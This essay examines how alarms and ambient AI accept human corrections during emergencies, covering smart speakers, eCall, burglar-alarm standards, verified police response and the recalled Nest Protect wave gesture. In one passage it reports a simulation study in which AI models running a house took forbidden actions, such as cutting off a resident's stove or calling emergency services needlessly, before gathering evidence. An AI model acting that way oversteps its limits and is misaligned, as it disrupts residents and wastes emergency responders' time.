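# How ambient AI systems should accept urgent corrections during emergencies

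## What it means to correct a machine's reading of an emergency

Ambient AI is software built into a home, vehicle, phone or building that senses and classifies what is happening without being asked. Much of what it classifies is routine, such as whether a room is empty, but some is urgent, such as a fire, crash, fall or break-in. Its situation reading is its current classification of events ("crash", "intruder", "nothing wrong"), and its next action depends on that reading. A person at the scene may know that the reading is wrong and tell the software to replace it with another. This instruction is called a reinterpretation command, and in an emergency the person may have only seconds to give it.

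Smart speakers are a simple case. Google's can listen for smoke alarms, carbon monoxide alarms and breaking glass if the owner pays for a subscription. They recognise the sound of a smoke alarm rather than detecting smoke themselves. According to Google's *Learn about sound detection for speakers & displays*, the speaker then records a clip and alerts the household's phones. Whoever picks up the phone can play the clip, listen live for up to three minutes, dismiss the event, or tap a button to call the emergency services near the home. The speaker cannot place that call itself. Amazon's *Sound Detection FAQs* describe nearly the same arrangement for Alexa.

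The equivalent in cars is eCall, an emergency call system that the EU and the UK have required in newly approved models since 2018. *Spoiler Alert* (Reed, 2025), a review for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity, describes how a call works. A collision violent enough to set off the airbags also sets off the call. The car opens a voice line to an operator and sends up to 140 bytes of data, including its position, direction of travel and number of fastened seat belts. The operator talks to anyone in the car who can talk, and decides whether to connect the call to the police, ambulance, fire service or coastguard. A threshold on a crash sensor is a crude classifier by 2026 standards, but the process has the same steps as the speaker's, and a person can intervene at each one.

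| Link | Speaker | Car | What a person can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensing | Microphone picks up a sound | Sensors register a jolt | Change what the sensor receives: move the pan, turn off the microphone |
| Classifying | "Smoke alarm" | "Severe crash" | Supply another reading: "that's the toast" |
| Acting | Saves a clip | Opens a voice line | Stop the action, or start a different one |
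| Notifying | Alerts the household's phones | Sends data to an operator, who may bring in the police | Tell the recipients that the alarm was wrong, or that it was too mild |

Corrections get more expensive further down. Someone who takes the pan off the heat in time has misled nobody. Once a dispatcher has sent a crew, several people and several computer systems hold the wrong reading, and correcting the first machine does nothing about the rest. (Burglar alarms deal with this by having one period for aborting an alarm before it leaves the building and another for cancelling it afterwards.)

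Recent products add more AI to the classifying link. In September 2026, *Arlo's new AI detection feature recognises break-ins and fires* (Morgan, 2026) reported that the camera maker Arlo was adding an AI "Threat Assessment" to its security service. In November, Google's home cameras began to include sounds such as sirens and breaking glass in their AI-written descriptions of events, according to *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* (Sharma, 2026). Such alerts can do good. *Amazon Alexa camera alerts homeowner to Spring Hill fire* (Kveglis, 2026) describes a Florida homeowner who received a camera alert early enough for firefighters to confine the fire to one room.

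A more detailed reading of an emergency can also be wrong in more ways. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a house in which the same smoke alarm can have four causes: a pan about to catch fire, a pan already burning, a resident cooking, or a faulty sensor. Turning off the stove prevents a fire in the first case but spoils the resident's meal in the third. The alert includes only its type, its time and the device that sent it, so the software has to find out the rest. Someone standing at the stove can usually tell the cause at a glance, which is the main reason to let people correct these systems.

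### Raising, lowering and redirecting

A person uses a raising command to tell the system that events are more serious than it has detected. One example is pressing the SOS button in a car whose crash sensors have registered nothing, which the European Commission says a witness to someone else's accident might do. Another is saying "Alexa, call for help", the phrase Amazon gives users for real emergencies on its *Alexa Emergency Assist* page.

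A person gives a lowering command to tell the system that there is no emergency, or a less serious one than it detected. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that monitors older adults and starts a 60-second safety check when it detects signs such as closed eyes or a person lying down. The person ends the check by saying "okay" or pressing a button. Someone who has only dozed off may not hear the robot's question, and if they don't answer, the robot goes into emergency mode.

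Redirecting commands are easier to overlook. The person agrees that there is an emergency but says it is of another kind or calls for another action. Reed recounts the Selby train crash of 2001, in which a tired driver's Land Rover left a motorway, ran down an embankment and stopped on a high-speed railway line. The driver got out and dialled 999. A passenger train hit the car during the call, a freight train then struck the derailed train, and ten people died. Reed argues that eCall, which did not yet exist, might have got the warning out sooner. But a crash sensor would have classified the event as a road crash, and of the eCalls that UK operators pass on, more than 95% go to the police. The driver knew that somebody had to stop the trains, which the sensor could not have detected.

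All three commands change the system's reading, which is different from stopping an action. Systems that confuse the two will mistake some stops for corrections and some corrections for stops. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026), a review of research on smart heating, makes a similar point about thermostats: "An override is one observable event but not one explanation." Someone who turns the heating down may be uncomfortable, short of money, or at odds with a housemate about the schedule.

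A command to silence a siren is just as ambiguous. "Silence the siren" may come from a person who has found burnt toast, or from a person who is looking at flames and cannot hear the emergency operator over the noise. If the system takes the second person's command as a correction, it may stop calling for help. If the first person says "this is not a fire" and the system treats that as a request for quiet, the siren starts again a few minutes later because the smoke has not cleared. Some people also press a button without having judged the situation at all. *Alarm Tones, Voice Warnings, and Musical Treatments*, a review of research on waking to alarms, quotes a firefighter who had pressed the button on a pager during an emergency and gone back to sleep. The safer design lets a silencing command stop the noise but keeps the system's reading of the emergency until someone disputes it.

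### False alarms, missed emergencies and rarity

A detector can err by raising a false alarm or by missing an emergency. ElMallah and colleagues put six AI models in charge of the simulated house and a robot in it, and the models failed 122 episodes. In 42 of these they did something the task forbade, such as interrupting the resident's cooking or needlessly calling the emergency services. In 16 they left out an intervention the task required. Three of the models sent 39 of their 40 commands to shut off the stove or the water main before they had taken any image. The highest scorer, Astra, switched off the stove about half a second after the alarm and identified the person cooking on it some 15 seconds later. Gemma, an open-weight model, made no forbidden intervention in the main comparison, but across its tests in that house it placed only one of the 20 required emergency calls.

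Designers who have to choose between false alarms and missed emergencies mostly choose false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach. Designers set the threshold very low so that few critical events are missed, and they accept the false alarms that result. How many false alarms they have to accept depends heavily on how rare the emergency is.

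Suppose that an emergency happens on 1 day in 10,000. A detector catches 99% of emergencies and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of ordinary days, which sounds excellent. Over a million days, spread across many homes, there are 100 emergencies, of which the detector catches 99. There are also 999,900 ordinary days, and 0.1% of those is about 1,000 false alarms. So 99 alarms out of roughly 1,099 are real, or 9%. Write p for the share of days with an emergency, h for the share of emergencies that the detector catches, and f for the share of ordinary days with a false alarm. Then:

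P(real emergency, given an alarm) = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Even if h were 100%, only about 9% of alarms would be real. To make half of them real, the designer would have to cut f tenfold, to about 0.01%.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba made this argument about collision warnings for drivers in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (1997). It applies more strongly to software that listens all day. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) calculates that a phone monitoring its surroundings for screams with a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 15 minutes of false alarms every 24 hours.

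This arithmetic applies to every lowering command. In the worked example, a person who calls out "false alarm" every time, without getting up to look, is right ten times in eleven. People do learn to expect false alarms. In April 2016 three fishermen drowned off Scotland when their boat flooded. *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* recounts that the crew had switched off the flood alarm because it kept waking them for nothing. The experimental evidence is more mixed. Participants in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored warnings once some were false, even in the more reliable condition, while some earlier simulator studies had found that people kept complying at quite different false alarm rates.

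Commands that raise an alarm can be mistaken too. More than 85% of the UK's eCall alerts in 2024 came from someone pressing the button, and Reed reports that about three-quarters of those were false alarms, compared with a third of the automatic ones. Children play with the button, and customers try it in showrooms. According to some Vauxhall and Peugeot manuals, owners change their privacy settings by pressing it together with the breakdown button. The figures count as false any call that the operator did not connect to an emergency service. This can include calls about a broken-down car, which a road authority would badly want to know about, so fewer than three-quarters of the presses were pointless. Even so, the figures are a reason not to assume that the human is right whenever human and machine disagree.

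### The person giving the command

The person at the scene has better information than the sensor but is often too stressed to use it well. A meta-analysis by Grant Shields and colleagues found that acute stress impairs working memory and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of handling a task. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, objected to how the meta-analysis sorted tests of inhibition, and Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the sorting. The dispute matters little here because recalling a code draws on working memory, and finding a second wording after the machine has rejected the first takes flexibility.

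A second meta-analysis, summarised in *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, found that stress significantly affected choices under uncertainty only when seeking rewards and taking risks was the wrong strategy. Going back to bed during an alarm because the cause is probably burnt toast again looks like such a choice.

*Self-Knowledge Dim-Out* reports that stress also makes people worse at telling their correct decisions from their incorrect ones. This is a problem for the most common safeguard in software, the question "Are you sure?", because answering it requires the same judgement that stress impairs. *The effects of three environmental factors on building evacuation time* cites an experiment in a virtual building where people under pressure tended to keep to familiar routes and adapt less. This may not carry over to devices, but if it does, it would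 be a mistake to depend on a gesture or phrase used only in emergencies.

Alarms also wake people up, and waking impairs reaction time, accuracy, memory and complex decisions, typically for up to half an hour, according to *Alarm Tones, Voice Warnings, and Musical Treatments*. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, had 24 people sleep in a driving simulator while the car drove itself, then woke them and gave them 30 seconds to take over. Those who woke from deeper sleep made more driving errors. Their heart rates rose along with their sleepiness, so a racing pulse on a smartwatch would be poor evidence that its wearer was alert. The participants had slept only about four hours the night before, which probably made them more impaired than a rested household would be.

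The circumstances of an emergency can also make a correction hard to give or to trust. The person must speak over the siren that the system has started, and speech recognition has more trouble with a frightened voice. After a crash, the person may be injured or unconscious; an eCall sends its data even if nobody in the car can speak. Two people may give opposite orders, one shouting that the kitchen is on fire and the other that it is only the grill. A burglar may also calmly tell the system that everything is fine.

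An apparent command may not come from anyone in the house. *PromptShield Home* (2026) studies cases in which a smart-home system mistakes television speech, conversation or text on a screen for a command. Acting on a command that nobody gave, or on a misunderstood one, is a misfire. The paper proposes that the system choose between executing a possible command, blocking it and asking the user. Overall accuracy is a useless score for this choice, because most situations in a home call for no action and a system that never acts already gets 82% of the cases right.

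A system can check a command by asking a question, taking a camera image, or using authentication, which means establishing that the person giving the command is who they claim to be or is entitled to give it. The central conflict is that every check takes time, but an unchecked command can be mistaken or hostile. How much checking a system can do depends on its time budget, the time left in which a correction can still change the outcome.

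In the simulated kitchen of ElMallah and colleagues, an overheating pan ignites 170 seconds after the smoke alarm. The models that looked before acting typically took 17 to 25 seconds to intervene, well before ignition. But those times exclude computing, because the simulation paused while the models computed. For the slowest of them, Qwen3.5-9B, computing typically took another 89 seconds, bringing the total to about 114. If it also had to wait 60 seconds for someone to say "okay", as with the robot for older adults, the pan would ignite before the wait ended.

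## Burglar alarms: time to abort, time to cancel and a code for coercion

Makers of burglar alarms in the United States have had written rules for human correction since 2000, when the first edition of ANSI/SIA CP-01, a voluntary standard for reducing false alarms, appeared. The current edition dates from 2019, according to the Security Industry Association's *ANSI/SIA CP-01-2019* (2019). The association's *Security System Standard* (2019), a public review draft of this edition, sets out the whole sequence step by step, though the published text may differ in details.

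The classifier in a basic burglar alarm is about as crude as the crash sensor behind eCall. Door contacts and motion sensors feed a control panel, and if one trips while the system is armed, the panel's situation reading is "intruder". The panel can distinguish an owner from a burglar only by a code or another credential, so nearly every correction it receives is a lowering command with authentication built in.

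Suppose a resident comes home and opens the front door while the system is armed. The panel starts an entry delay, in which it beeps and waits for the code. If no code comes, the siren starts and the abort window opens. To abort an alarm is to stop it before anyone outside has received it. When the abort window closes, the panel sends the alarm to a monitoring centre, a private control room whose staff try to reach the customer and may then call the police. From that moment the resident can only cancel, which means telling the people who have received the alarm to disregard it. With the draft's default settings the sequence runs as follows:

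| Time since the door opened | What the panel does | What a correct code achieves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0:00 to 0:30 (entry delay) | Beeps, with a sound distinct from the alarm | Turns the system off before the siren starts |
| 0:30 to 1:00 (abort window) | Sounds the siren but sends no alarm | Aborts: the monitoring centre gets no alarm |
| 1:00 (transmission) | Sends the alarm to the monitoring centre | Too late to abort |
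| 1:00 to at least 6:00 (cancel window) | Keeps the siren going until it times out | Cancels: the panel sends a second message withdrawing the alarm |
| After the cancel window | Depends on the manufacturer | Turns the system off, but the draft no longer requires a cancel message |

A sensor that the installer has set to trip instantly has no entry delay, so the system sends its alarm out of the building after 30 seconds. Installers can change the times within limits. The draft gives the longest permitted abort window as 45 seconds in the main text and 60 in the annexes, but in both places the entry delay and abort window together should not exceed one minute, which is already the total of the default times.

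The minute allowed for a correction also gives a burglar more time. *False Burglar Alarms* (Sampson, 2011), a guide for police published by the US Justice Department, notes that police and insurers in New South Wales found that most burglaries were over within five minutes. Waiting a minute therefore uses up a good part of the time in which a patrol could catch anyone.

### Easy to switch off, harder to set off by accident

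The draft requires the panel to accept a correction in a single step. The resident types the code, without any extra key, or presents a credential such as a tag. There is no menu or confirmation prompt, which suits someone fumbling at a keypad while a siren sounds.

The keypad goes quiet when someone enters the first digit. The sound resumes if the code is wrong or the person stops typing for longer than the manufacturer allows. The draft gives no reason for this rule, but it plausibly helps people concentrate on the remaining digits. It carries little risk, because only the noise changes. The draft's test procedure checks that the entry delay is still 30 seconds after a wrong code, so an intruder cannot extend it by typing at random. The rule for the abort window also covers only the keypad sound, so the main siren need not stop. The panel treats the first digit as an attempt to correct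 it, but does not change the alarm status until the rest of the code is entered.

After an abort, the panel announces that it sent no alarm. After a cancel, it announces that it sent the cancel message. Both announcements are on by default, and without them the resident would not know whether to expect a patrol car. The second announcement confirms only that the message left the building. People can still act on an alarm after somebody has cancelled it, as a later case at a school shows.

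When somebody switches off an alarm that has already been sent, the panel must also show which sensors tripped. Someone who cancelled too readily, assuming the cat had set it off, can then see that the back door opened.

Raising an alarm by hand takes two actions, such as pressing two separated buttons together, lifting a cover and pressing what is under it, or tapping an emergency icon and then a second one. Holding down a single button does not comply. Calling off the alarm takes only one step because that step includes a secret code, which an accidental touch is very unlikely to reproduce. The panic button has to work for a guest or a child who knows no code, so the second action is its only protection against being set off by accident.

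The draft requires no abort window for fire, carbon monoxide or gas. A fire grows while the panel waits, and carbon monoxide can leave the people in the house too drowsy to correct anything. For smoke detectors, the draft instead offers an optional automatic check, in which the panel resets the detector and waits for it to trip again. This check is off by default, and the draft's rules on delay and verification do not apply to carbon monoxide detectors.

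### When the panel doubts its owner

Some of the draft's rules deal with mistakes people make on the way out. A resident may arm the system as if leaving and then stay in. If no one has gone through the door when the exit time runs out, the panel by default arms itself in "stay" mode, which leaves some sensors off so that people can move around indoors. This in effect overrides the resident's command, because the evidence suggests that they meant something else.

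If a door is left open at the end of the exit time, the siren sounds at once, while the person is probably still within earshot. The panel then waits for the entry delay and abort window to pass before it sends anything. If it sends an alarm, it adds a message that the cause may be an exit error. If an alarm occurs in the first two minutes after the exit time, the panel adds a similar message that someone has only just armed the system. Neither message stops the alarm, but both give the operator at the monitoring centre a reason to suspect a mistake by the owner before a burglary.

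The 2019 draft also allows corrections by phone. A customer can choose to have certain sensors notify their phone first. Unless they "withhold" the alarm before the delay ends, the panel sends it. (Phones that detect car crashes use a similar countdown.) Withholding silences the siren but leaves the system armed, so the next sensor to trip starts a fresh alarm. This is a narrower correction than typing the code at the door, which turns the whole burglar system off. The panel also logs the decision and reports to the monitoring centre which sensor's alarm the customer withheld.

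A person on a phone miles from the house knows less about what is happening there than a person in the hall. The draft requires messages sent through a remote device to be distinguishable from those sent from the panel itself, so the monitoring centre can take the difference into account.

### A code for coercion

Authentication doesn't help when a burglar is forcing the owner to disarm the alarm, so some systems accept a duress code, which appears to switch the alarm off but silently reports that someone is coercing the user. The panel has to behave as if it had accepted an ordinary correction. The draft therefore exempts duress alarms from the requirement to sound and from the rule that the panel must display a past alarm when somebody disarms it.

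The draft forbids panels from deriving the duress code from the ordinary one, for example by adding a digit to it. The panel must also reject a duress code that matches any other code in the system. A derived code would be much easier to remember, but people type the ordinary code every day, and a single slip could silently call for armed help. Suppose that each household types its code three times a day and that one entry in 10,000 accidentally produces the duress code. A city with 70,000 alarm systems would then have more than 7,600 false duress calls a year.

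Such calls are hard to filter out. A monitoring centre can ring a customer to ask about an ordinary burglar alarm, but ringing about a duress alarm could expose the person who sent it. Sampson thinks it is unrealistic to ask for extra verification of alarms that people activate themselves, and expects many of them to be false anyway.

The draft leaves the feature off unless somebody enables it, which prevents misfires in homes where nobody has explained the duress code or nobody remembers it. But in a home with the factory settings, a burglar who forces the owner to type the usual code silences the alarm just as the owner would. Even where the feature is on, the owner has to recall a rarely used number under stress. CP-01 gives weaker protection against a rare and terrible event in exchange for fewer false calls.

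### How often the alarm is wrong

In 2023, Seattle's 911 centre received about 13,000 burglary calls from alarm companies. According to the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*, fewer than 4% involved a confirmed crime that led to an arrest or a report, and most came from a homeowner or employee tripping a sensor. The Toronto Police Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that 97% of alarm calls there are false. Sampson puts the United States figure at 94 to 98% and says each false alarm takes about 20 minutes, usually for two officers.

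These percentages cover only alarms that reach the police. They exclude alarms that residents abort by typing the code within the first minute, so they cannot show how many false alarms the abort window prevents. A call without a confirmed crime is also not necessarily a false alarm in the everyday sense, because a burglar who tries a door, hears the siren and runs may leave nothing for an officer to find. Under Seattle's municipal code, an alarm also counts as false if the monitoring company cancels the dispatch.

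The alarm industry prefers to cite the share of users who have no false alarms in a year. Steve Keefer of the Security Industry Alarm Coalition (SIAC) told Bosch (2024), in *Seattle Adopts Verified Alarm Response, Raising Alarm Industry & Public Safety Concerns*, that this share is 85%, or about 60,000 users in Seattle. This is compatible with the police figures. If 60,000 is 85%, Seattle has about 70,000 alarm users, and 13,000 calls a year is about one call per user every five years. But at most 520 of those calls were linked to a confirmed crime, which is one per user every 135 years or more. Because burglaries of any one building are so rare, a system can go years without a false alarm and still be wrong nearly every time it calls the police.

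Estimates of how often users are at fault vary widely. Sampson cites a British study that attributed about half of alarm activations to user error. In Security Sales & Integration's *Utah City Claims False Alarm Rate Lowest in the Nation*, a police official in Sandy, Utah, attributed 80% of false alarms to users. The industry also says that users cause the largest share, but companies that make and install the equipment have an interest in saying so.

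The category is also loose. The False Alarm Reduction Association's *False Alarm Reduction Program for YOUR Home or Workplace* (2019) includes everything from insecure doors to forgotten passcodes. Sampson also counts wandering pets and helium balloons. An abort window helps someone who has just mistyped a code, but it doesn't help when a balloon sets off the alarm in an empty house, because nobody is there to correct the panel.

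Sampson reports that the false alarm rate may be up to three times higher for businesses than for homes, because more people arm and disarm the systems and the systems are more complicated. A code shared by several employees, some of them new, is a poor safeguard even if they have a long time to enter it.

The City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring* lists fees that increase the later an alarm company cancels a burglar alarm. The company pays nothing if it cancels before the police send anyone, $30 if it cancels while officers are on their way, and $115 if they arrive and find the alarm false. The fee for a false panic, duress or robbery alarm is $230. Companies commonly pass these fees on to their customers, who therefore have a reason to cancel quickly.

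But the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Summary of Responses to False Burglar Alarms* lists accepting cancellations as a response with limited effect, partly because it adds to the calls that dispatchers must handle. It also lists escalating fines as having limited effect. After Toronto raised its fee from $83.50 to $130 in 2010, alarm companies still reported more than 23,000 alarms, 97% of them false.

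### Police who want evidence first

Some police forces no longer rely on owners to withdraw false alarms and instead ask the alarm company for evidence before they send anyone, a policy usually called verified response. Under CP-01, a sensor's reading becomes an alarm if the owner doesn't respond, but police forces with this policy stay away unless someone supplies evidence.

Salt Lake City adopted the policy in 2000. The year before, crime had caused only 0.3% of its alarm calls. Sampson reports that the change freed the equivalent of five full-time officers and shortened response times to other calls. Alarm calls typically fell by around 90% in cities with such policies. A large drop is to be expected when the police refuse most calls, and it does not measure how many real burglaries they missed by doing so.

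Toronto followed in September 2018 and Seattle on 1 October 2024. Seattle's police had shrunk from nearly 1,400 officers before the pandemic to about 930 by then, according to Bosch. They no longer respond to a sensor alone, but they do respond if audio, video or an eyewitness indicates a break-in. Toronto also accepts alarms from more than one sensor zone. That test is rather weak against user error, because an owner who has forgotten the code may trip the front door sensor and then the hall motion sensor, just as a burglar would.

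Audio verification has a poor record too. Sampson lists reviews from 2006 in which police found that 80% of audio-verified alarms in London were false, 82% in Salt Lake City, 92% in and around Burien, Washington, and 96% in Fremont, California. Microphones and their software have improved a great deal since, so today's figures may be much better. Still, "verified" can mean very different things depending on the method.

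All three cities exempt panic and duress alarms, since a person has already judged the situation, which a sensor cannot do. The exemption tempts companies to relabel ordinary alarms. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises cities to forbid alarm companies from classifying burglar alarms as duress alarms, and to charge for false duress calls.

Keefer objects mostly to who would bear the cost of Seattle's policy. Customers who had caused no false alarms would have to pay for cameras to keep a service they already had, and large commercial buildings would pay most. The police announced the change in a letter of 13 September, which left less than three weeks to arrange guards or new equipment for thousands of accounts. He also expected some owners to check their premises themselves, against advice, and thought they might encounter a burglar.

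He also raised a problem that money does not solve. People who arm the system in "stay" mode at night turn off the indoor video so that it does not react to them. If a door contact trips at two in the morning, there is no footage, so no patrol comes. The people in the house can still press a panic button or dial 911, but only if they wake up and realise what is happening. For them, the policy has replaced an automatic call with a raising command they must give themselves.

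SIAC would rather limit the policy to repeat offenders. How well that would work depends on how much a few locations contribute to the false alarms. Sampson cites figures from Salem, Oregon, where 2,643 locations produced 5,688 alarm calls. If each location had got one response before the stricter rule applied, the police would still have answered 46% of those calls.

The main disagreement is over the small share of alarms that are real. Seattle had as many as 520 such calls in 2023. The case for verified response is that cameras and witnesses will confirm many of them, and that an officer sent to the rest would usually arrive too late. Police told the Associated Press (2014) that most burglars are in and out in minutes. Sampson also cites a study in which police were more likely to catch burglars in the act at premises without alarms, where a neighbour who has seen something tends to make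 the call.

Seattle's results so far are inconclusive. The Seattle Police Department's *2025 SPD Year in Review* (2026) reports that overall crime fell by 18% in 2025, the first full calendar year of the policy. That figure covers all crime, so it is little evidence about break-ins at buildings with alarms.

### Scoring the alarm

The alarm industry's own answer to police scepticism is a standard called AVS-01, which grades each burglar alarm before it reaches the emergency call centre. The levels appear in a marked-up revision of The Monitoring Association's *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard* (2024):

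| Level | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No call to the police | An authorised person cancels in time |
| 1 | A call with little or no further information | A door sensor trips and nobody answers the phone |
| 2 | Somebody is there, or very probably is, with unknown intent | Video of a person whom staff cannot identify |
| 3 | Apparent threat to property | Broken glass on camera |
| 4 | Apparent threat to life | A weapon, or the sound of gunfire |

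Every burglar alarm starts at level 1. The operator, with or without help from software, then looks for reasons to move it up or down. An alarm that stays at level 1 is essentially the sensor-only alarm that Seattle's police no longer answer. Staff do less checking as the possible harm grows. At levels 1 and 2, they try to reach the customer before calling the police. At level 3 they may skip this step if local rules and the instructions on the account allow it, and at level 4 they call the police straight away.

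If a cancel arrives before the centre has called the police, the alarm drops to level 0 and the centre does not call them. If it arrives later, staff must contact the police and try to call off the response. A cancel from an unauthorised code raises the alarm level instead. AVS-01 lists it among the signs of level 2 because it suggests that somebody is in the building who should not be.

Authentication often only determines whether a command takes effect. AVS-01 also uses a failed command as information about what is happening. But an owner acting under coercion enters an authorised code, so the alarm falls to level 0 unless that code is a duress code.

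The five levels reflect both how certain the centre is that somebody is there, which increases from level 1 to 2, and how dangerous the person's behaviour appears, which increases from level 2 to 4. The standard doesn't assign probabilities to the levels, so a police dispatcher who hears "level 2" learns what kind of evidence exists but not how often such evidence is right.

While drafting the standard, The Monitoring Association collected data from alarm companies on 1,502 actual alarms and 18,595 false ones, according to SEN's *TMA Working on AVS-01 Alarm Validation Standard*, a trade report from that period. The drafters looked for patterns that distinguished the two groups, and asked police and call centre staff which details made them confident that a crime was in progress. About 7.5% of the alarms were real, roughly twice the upper limit in Seattle, so either the companies did not send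 a representative sample or they counted real alarms differently. The data can still help to identify useful clues, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many level 2 alarms in a given city are real.

AVS-01 requires centres to keep for at least 12 months the reasons for every decision to raise or lower an alarm, and to check a random sample of their alarms at least every 90 days. Matching those records with police reports would show how often each level was right, and how often a cancelled alarm had been a real burglary.

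Industry bodies with a stake in the outcome publish both standards. Customers buy monitored alarms expecting the police to come, so the product loses value whenever a city stops responding to sensors. Cutting false alarms and grading the rest helps preserve that response. The committee behind AVS-01 included people from ADT and SimpliSafe, both listed among the certified centres in The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard*. It also included police officers, a sheriffs' association and emergency call centre officials, and the International Association of Chiefs of Police has passed a resolution on the standard.

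None of this makes the rules bad. The alarm industry suffers when the police lose patience, so it has a good reason to prevent false alarms. It has less reason to ask whether the police should come at all, and it campaigns against cities that raise the question. VoterVoice, a site for contacting politicians, hosted a ready-made message urging Seattle's council to restore police response whenever an alarm trips. *SIAC Brings Alarm Industry Perspective to IACP Policy Discussions* (Bosch, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the police chiefs' association was considering changes to its model alarm ordinance and SIAC was advising on them.

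## A smoke alarm silenced by a wave of the hand

Anyone who can reach a smoke alarm can silence it without the kind of code a burglar alarm requires. Hardly anyone has a malicious reason to silence one, and a guest who burns the toast should be able to stop the noise. Accidental commands to silence the alarm are the greater danger.

In November 2013, Nest Labs began selling the Nest Protect, a connected smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that cost about $130. A feature called Nest Wave, which was on by default, let people silence some of its alerts by waving an arm vigorously near the unit. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Citing safety fears, Nest will halt sales of its Protect smoke alarm*, the launch announcement promised "no more swinging towels or brooms".

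Nest stopped selling the alarm on 3 April 2014. MacRumors (2014) quoted an open letter in which Nest's chief executive, Tony Fadell, wrote that a "unique combination of circumstances" in a laboratory test had made the company question whether people could activate the feature by accident. Nest stated more plainly in its safety notice that the software could mistake other movements near the unit for a wave and delay the alarm during a fire.

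The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall on 21 May. CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014) puts the number of units at about 440,000 and lists no reports of incidents, injuries or property damage. Health Canada's notice of the same joint recall, *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke + Carbon Monoxide Alarm* (2014), gives lower figures of about 200,000 units sold in the United States and 31,000 in Canada. The fault affected alarms worldwide, so the CPSC's figure may include units sold in other countries.

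Nest had already begun switching the feature off remotely, so most owners did not have to return their alarms. But the update reached only alarms that were online and linked to a Nest account. Other alarms kept the fault, and their owners had to connect them or ask for a refund. When Nest resumed sales on 16 June, it left the wave feature disabled and told customers to press the button, which it had made large "so it's easy to hit".

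### Why a wave was the wrong signal

The wave was a lowering command, and the fault was a misfire. The fault was serious because a misfire was most likely when the command would do the most harm. In a real fire, people run past the alarm, pull on coats, carry children and fan smoke away from their faces, and these movements could be mistaken for the wave of someone who has burnt the toast. Nest did not publish exactly which movements triggered the fault, but the CPSC's description of the hazard as "activity near the product during a fire" is consistent with these examples.

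A gesture is useful as a signal for "false alarm" only if people make it more often during false alarms than during fires. In terms of odds:

odds of fire after the movement = odds of fire before it × P(movement, given a fire) / P(movement, given a false alarm)

If people are equally likely to wave their arms whether or not there is a fire, the movement isn't evidence either way. If they are more likely to wave during a fire, the movement is evidence of one, and silencing the alarm is the wrong response.

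Even a gesture that passes this test can be dangerous. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 alarms signal real fires. Residents wave at 60% of the 9,900 false alarms, and in 20% of the fires somebody's movements look like a wave. The alarm then detects 5,960 waves, of which 5,940, or 99.7%, come during false alarms. That percentage makes the gesture seem safe, but the feature would still interfere with the alarm in one fire out of five.

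The lack of reported incidents is weak reassurance, because the product had been on sale for less than five months and few owners would have had a fire in that time. Nest told customers that nobody could silence the alarm once smoke reached emergency levels. If that limit also applied to a misread wave, the delay would have lasted only until the smoke reached that level. Neither recall notice gives the length of the delay.

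The wave was a single step, like typing the code on a burglar alarm, but it required no secret and no contact with the device. A button requires no secret either, but people running for the door are very unlikely to press one on the ceiling by accident.

### How long people have

A short delay matters because modern rooms burn quickly. The UL Fire Safety Research Institute's *NEW Comparison of Natural and Synthetic Home Furnishings* reports four experiments with pairs of identical living rooms. One room in each pair was furnished mostly with synthetic materials such as polyester and polyurethane foam, and the other mostly with natural ones such as cotton and wood. The institute lit each room with a small flame and timed flashover, the point at which nearly everything in a room ignites almost at once. The synthetic rooms reached flashover in 3 minutes 20 seconds to 4 minutes 50 seconds. One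 natural room took 29 and a half minutes, and the others took more than 30.

Furniture rules also affect how quickly a room fire reaches flashover. In burns by the Southwest Research Institute, a US laboratory, rooms with American and French furnishings reached flashover in five to six minutes, while a room with British furnishings took 22 minutes (SwRI, 2020).

These times are measured from ignition, and people have less time than that to escape. The alarm can't sound until there is smoke, and smoke can incapacitate someone before flashover, even in another part of the house. OCFA, a Californian fire authority, cites a federal estimate that people may have less than two minutes to get out once the alarm sounds. Smouldering fires can take hours to burst into flame, but a person woken by an alarm cannot tell from the sound which kind of fire it is. This is why the burglar alarm standard gives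 fire alarms no abort window.

### What a hush button may do

Smoke alarms sold in the United States generally follow the safety standard UL 217, which requires every alarm to have a way of silencing it, usually called a hush button. According to the *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2023) from Intertek, a product-testing company, hushing an alarm may reduce its sensitivity for at most ten minutes, after which it must return to normal automatically. During that time, the alarm must keep detecting smoke and show by light or sound that it has been hushed.

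The smoke limit is the most important part. The standard measures smoke by how much light it blocks over one foot. During a hush, the density that triggers the alarm may rise to no more than 125% of the highest density at which the model normally responds. In the standard's example, it rises from 4% per foot to 5%. Across a ten-foot room, smoke at those densities would block about 34% and 40% of the light. If the smoke gets thicker than the limit, then no matter what the person pressed, the alarm sounds again.

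Without this override, the time limit would give little protection, because ten minutes is two to three times as long as the synthetic rooms took to reach flashover. With the override, the hush works as a small change in threshold. The resident has claimed that the smoke is harmless, and the alarm stays silent only while the smoke is thin enough for that to be plausible.

Repeated hushes can also silence an alarm for more than ten minutes in total. On alarms from Kidde, another manufacturer, each hush lasts about eight minutes, and people can repeat it until the air clears, though dense smoke overrides it each time.

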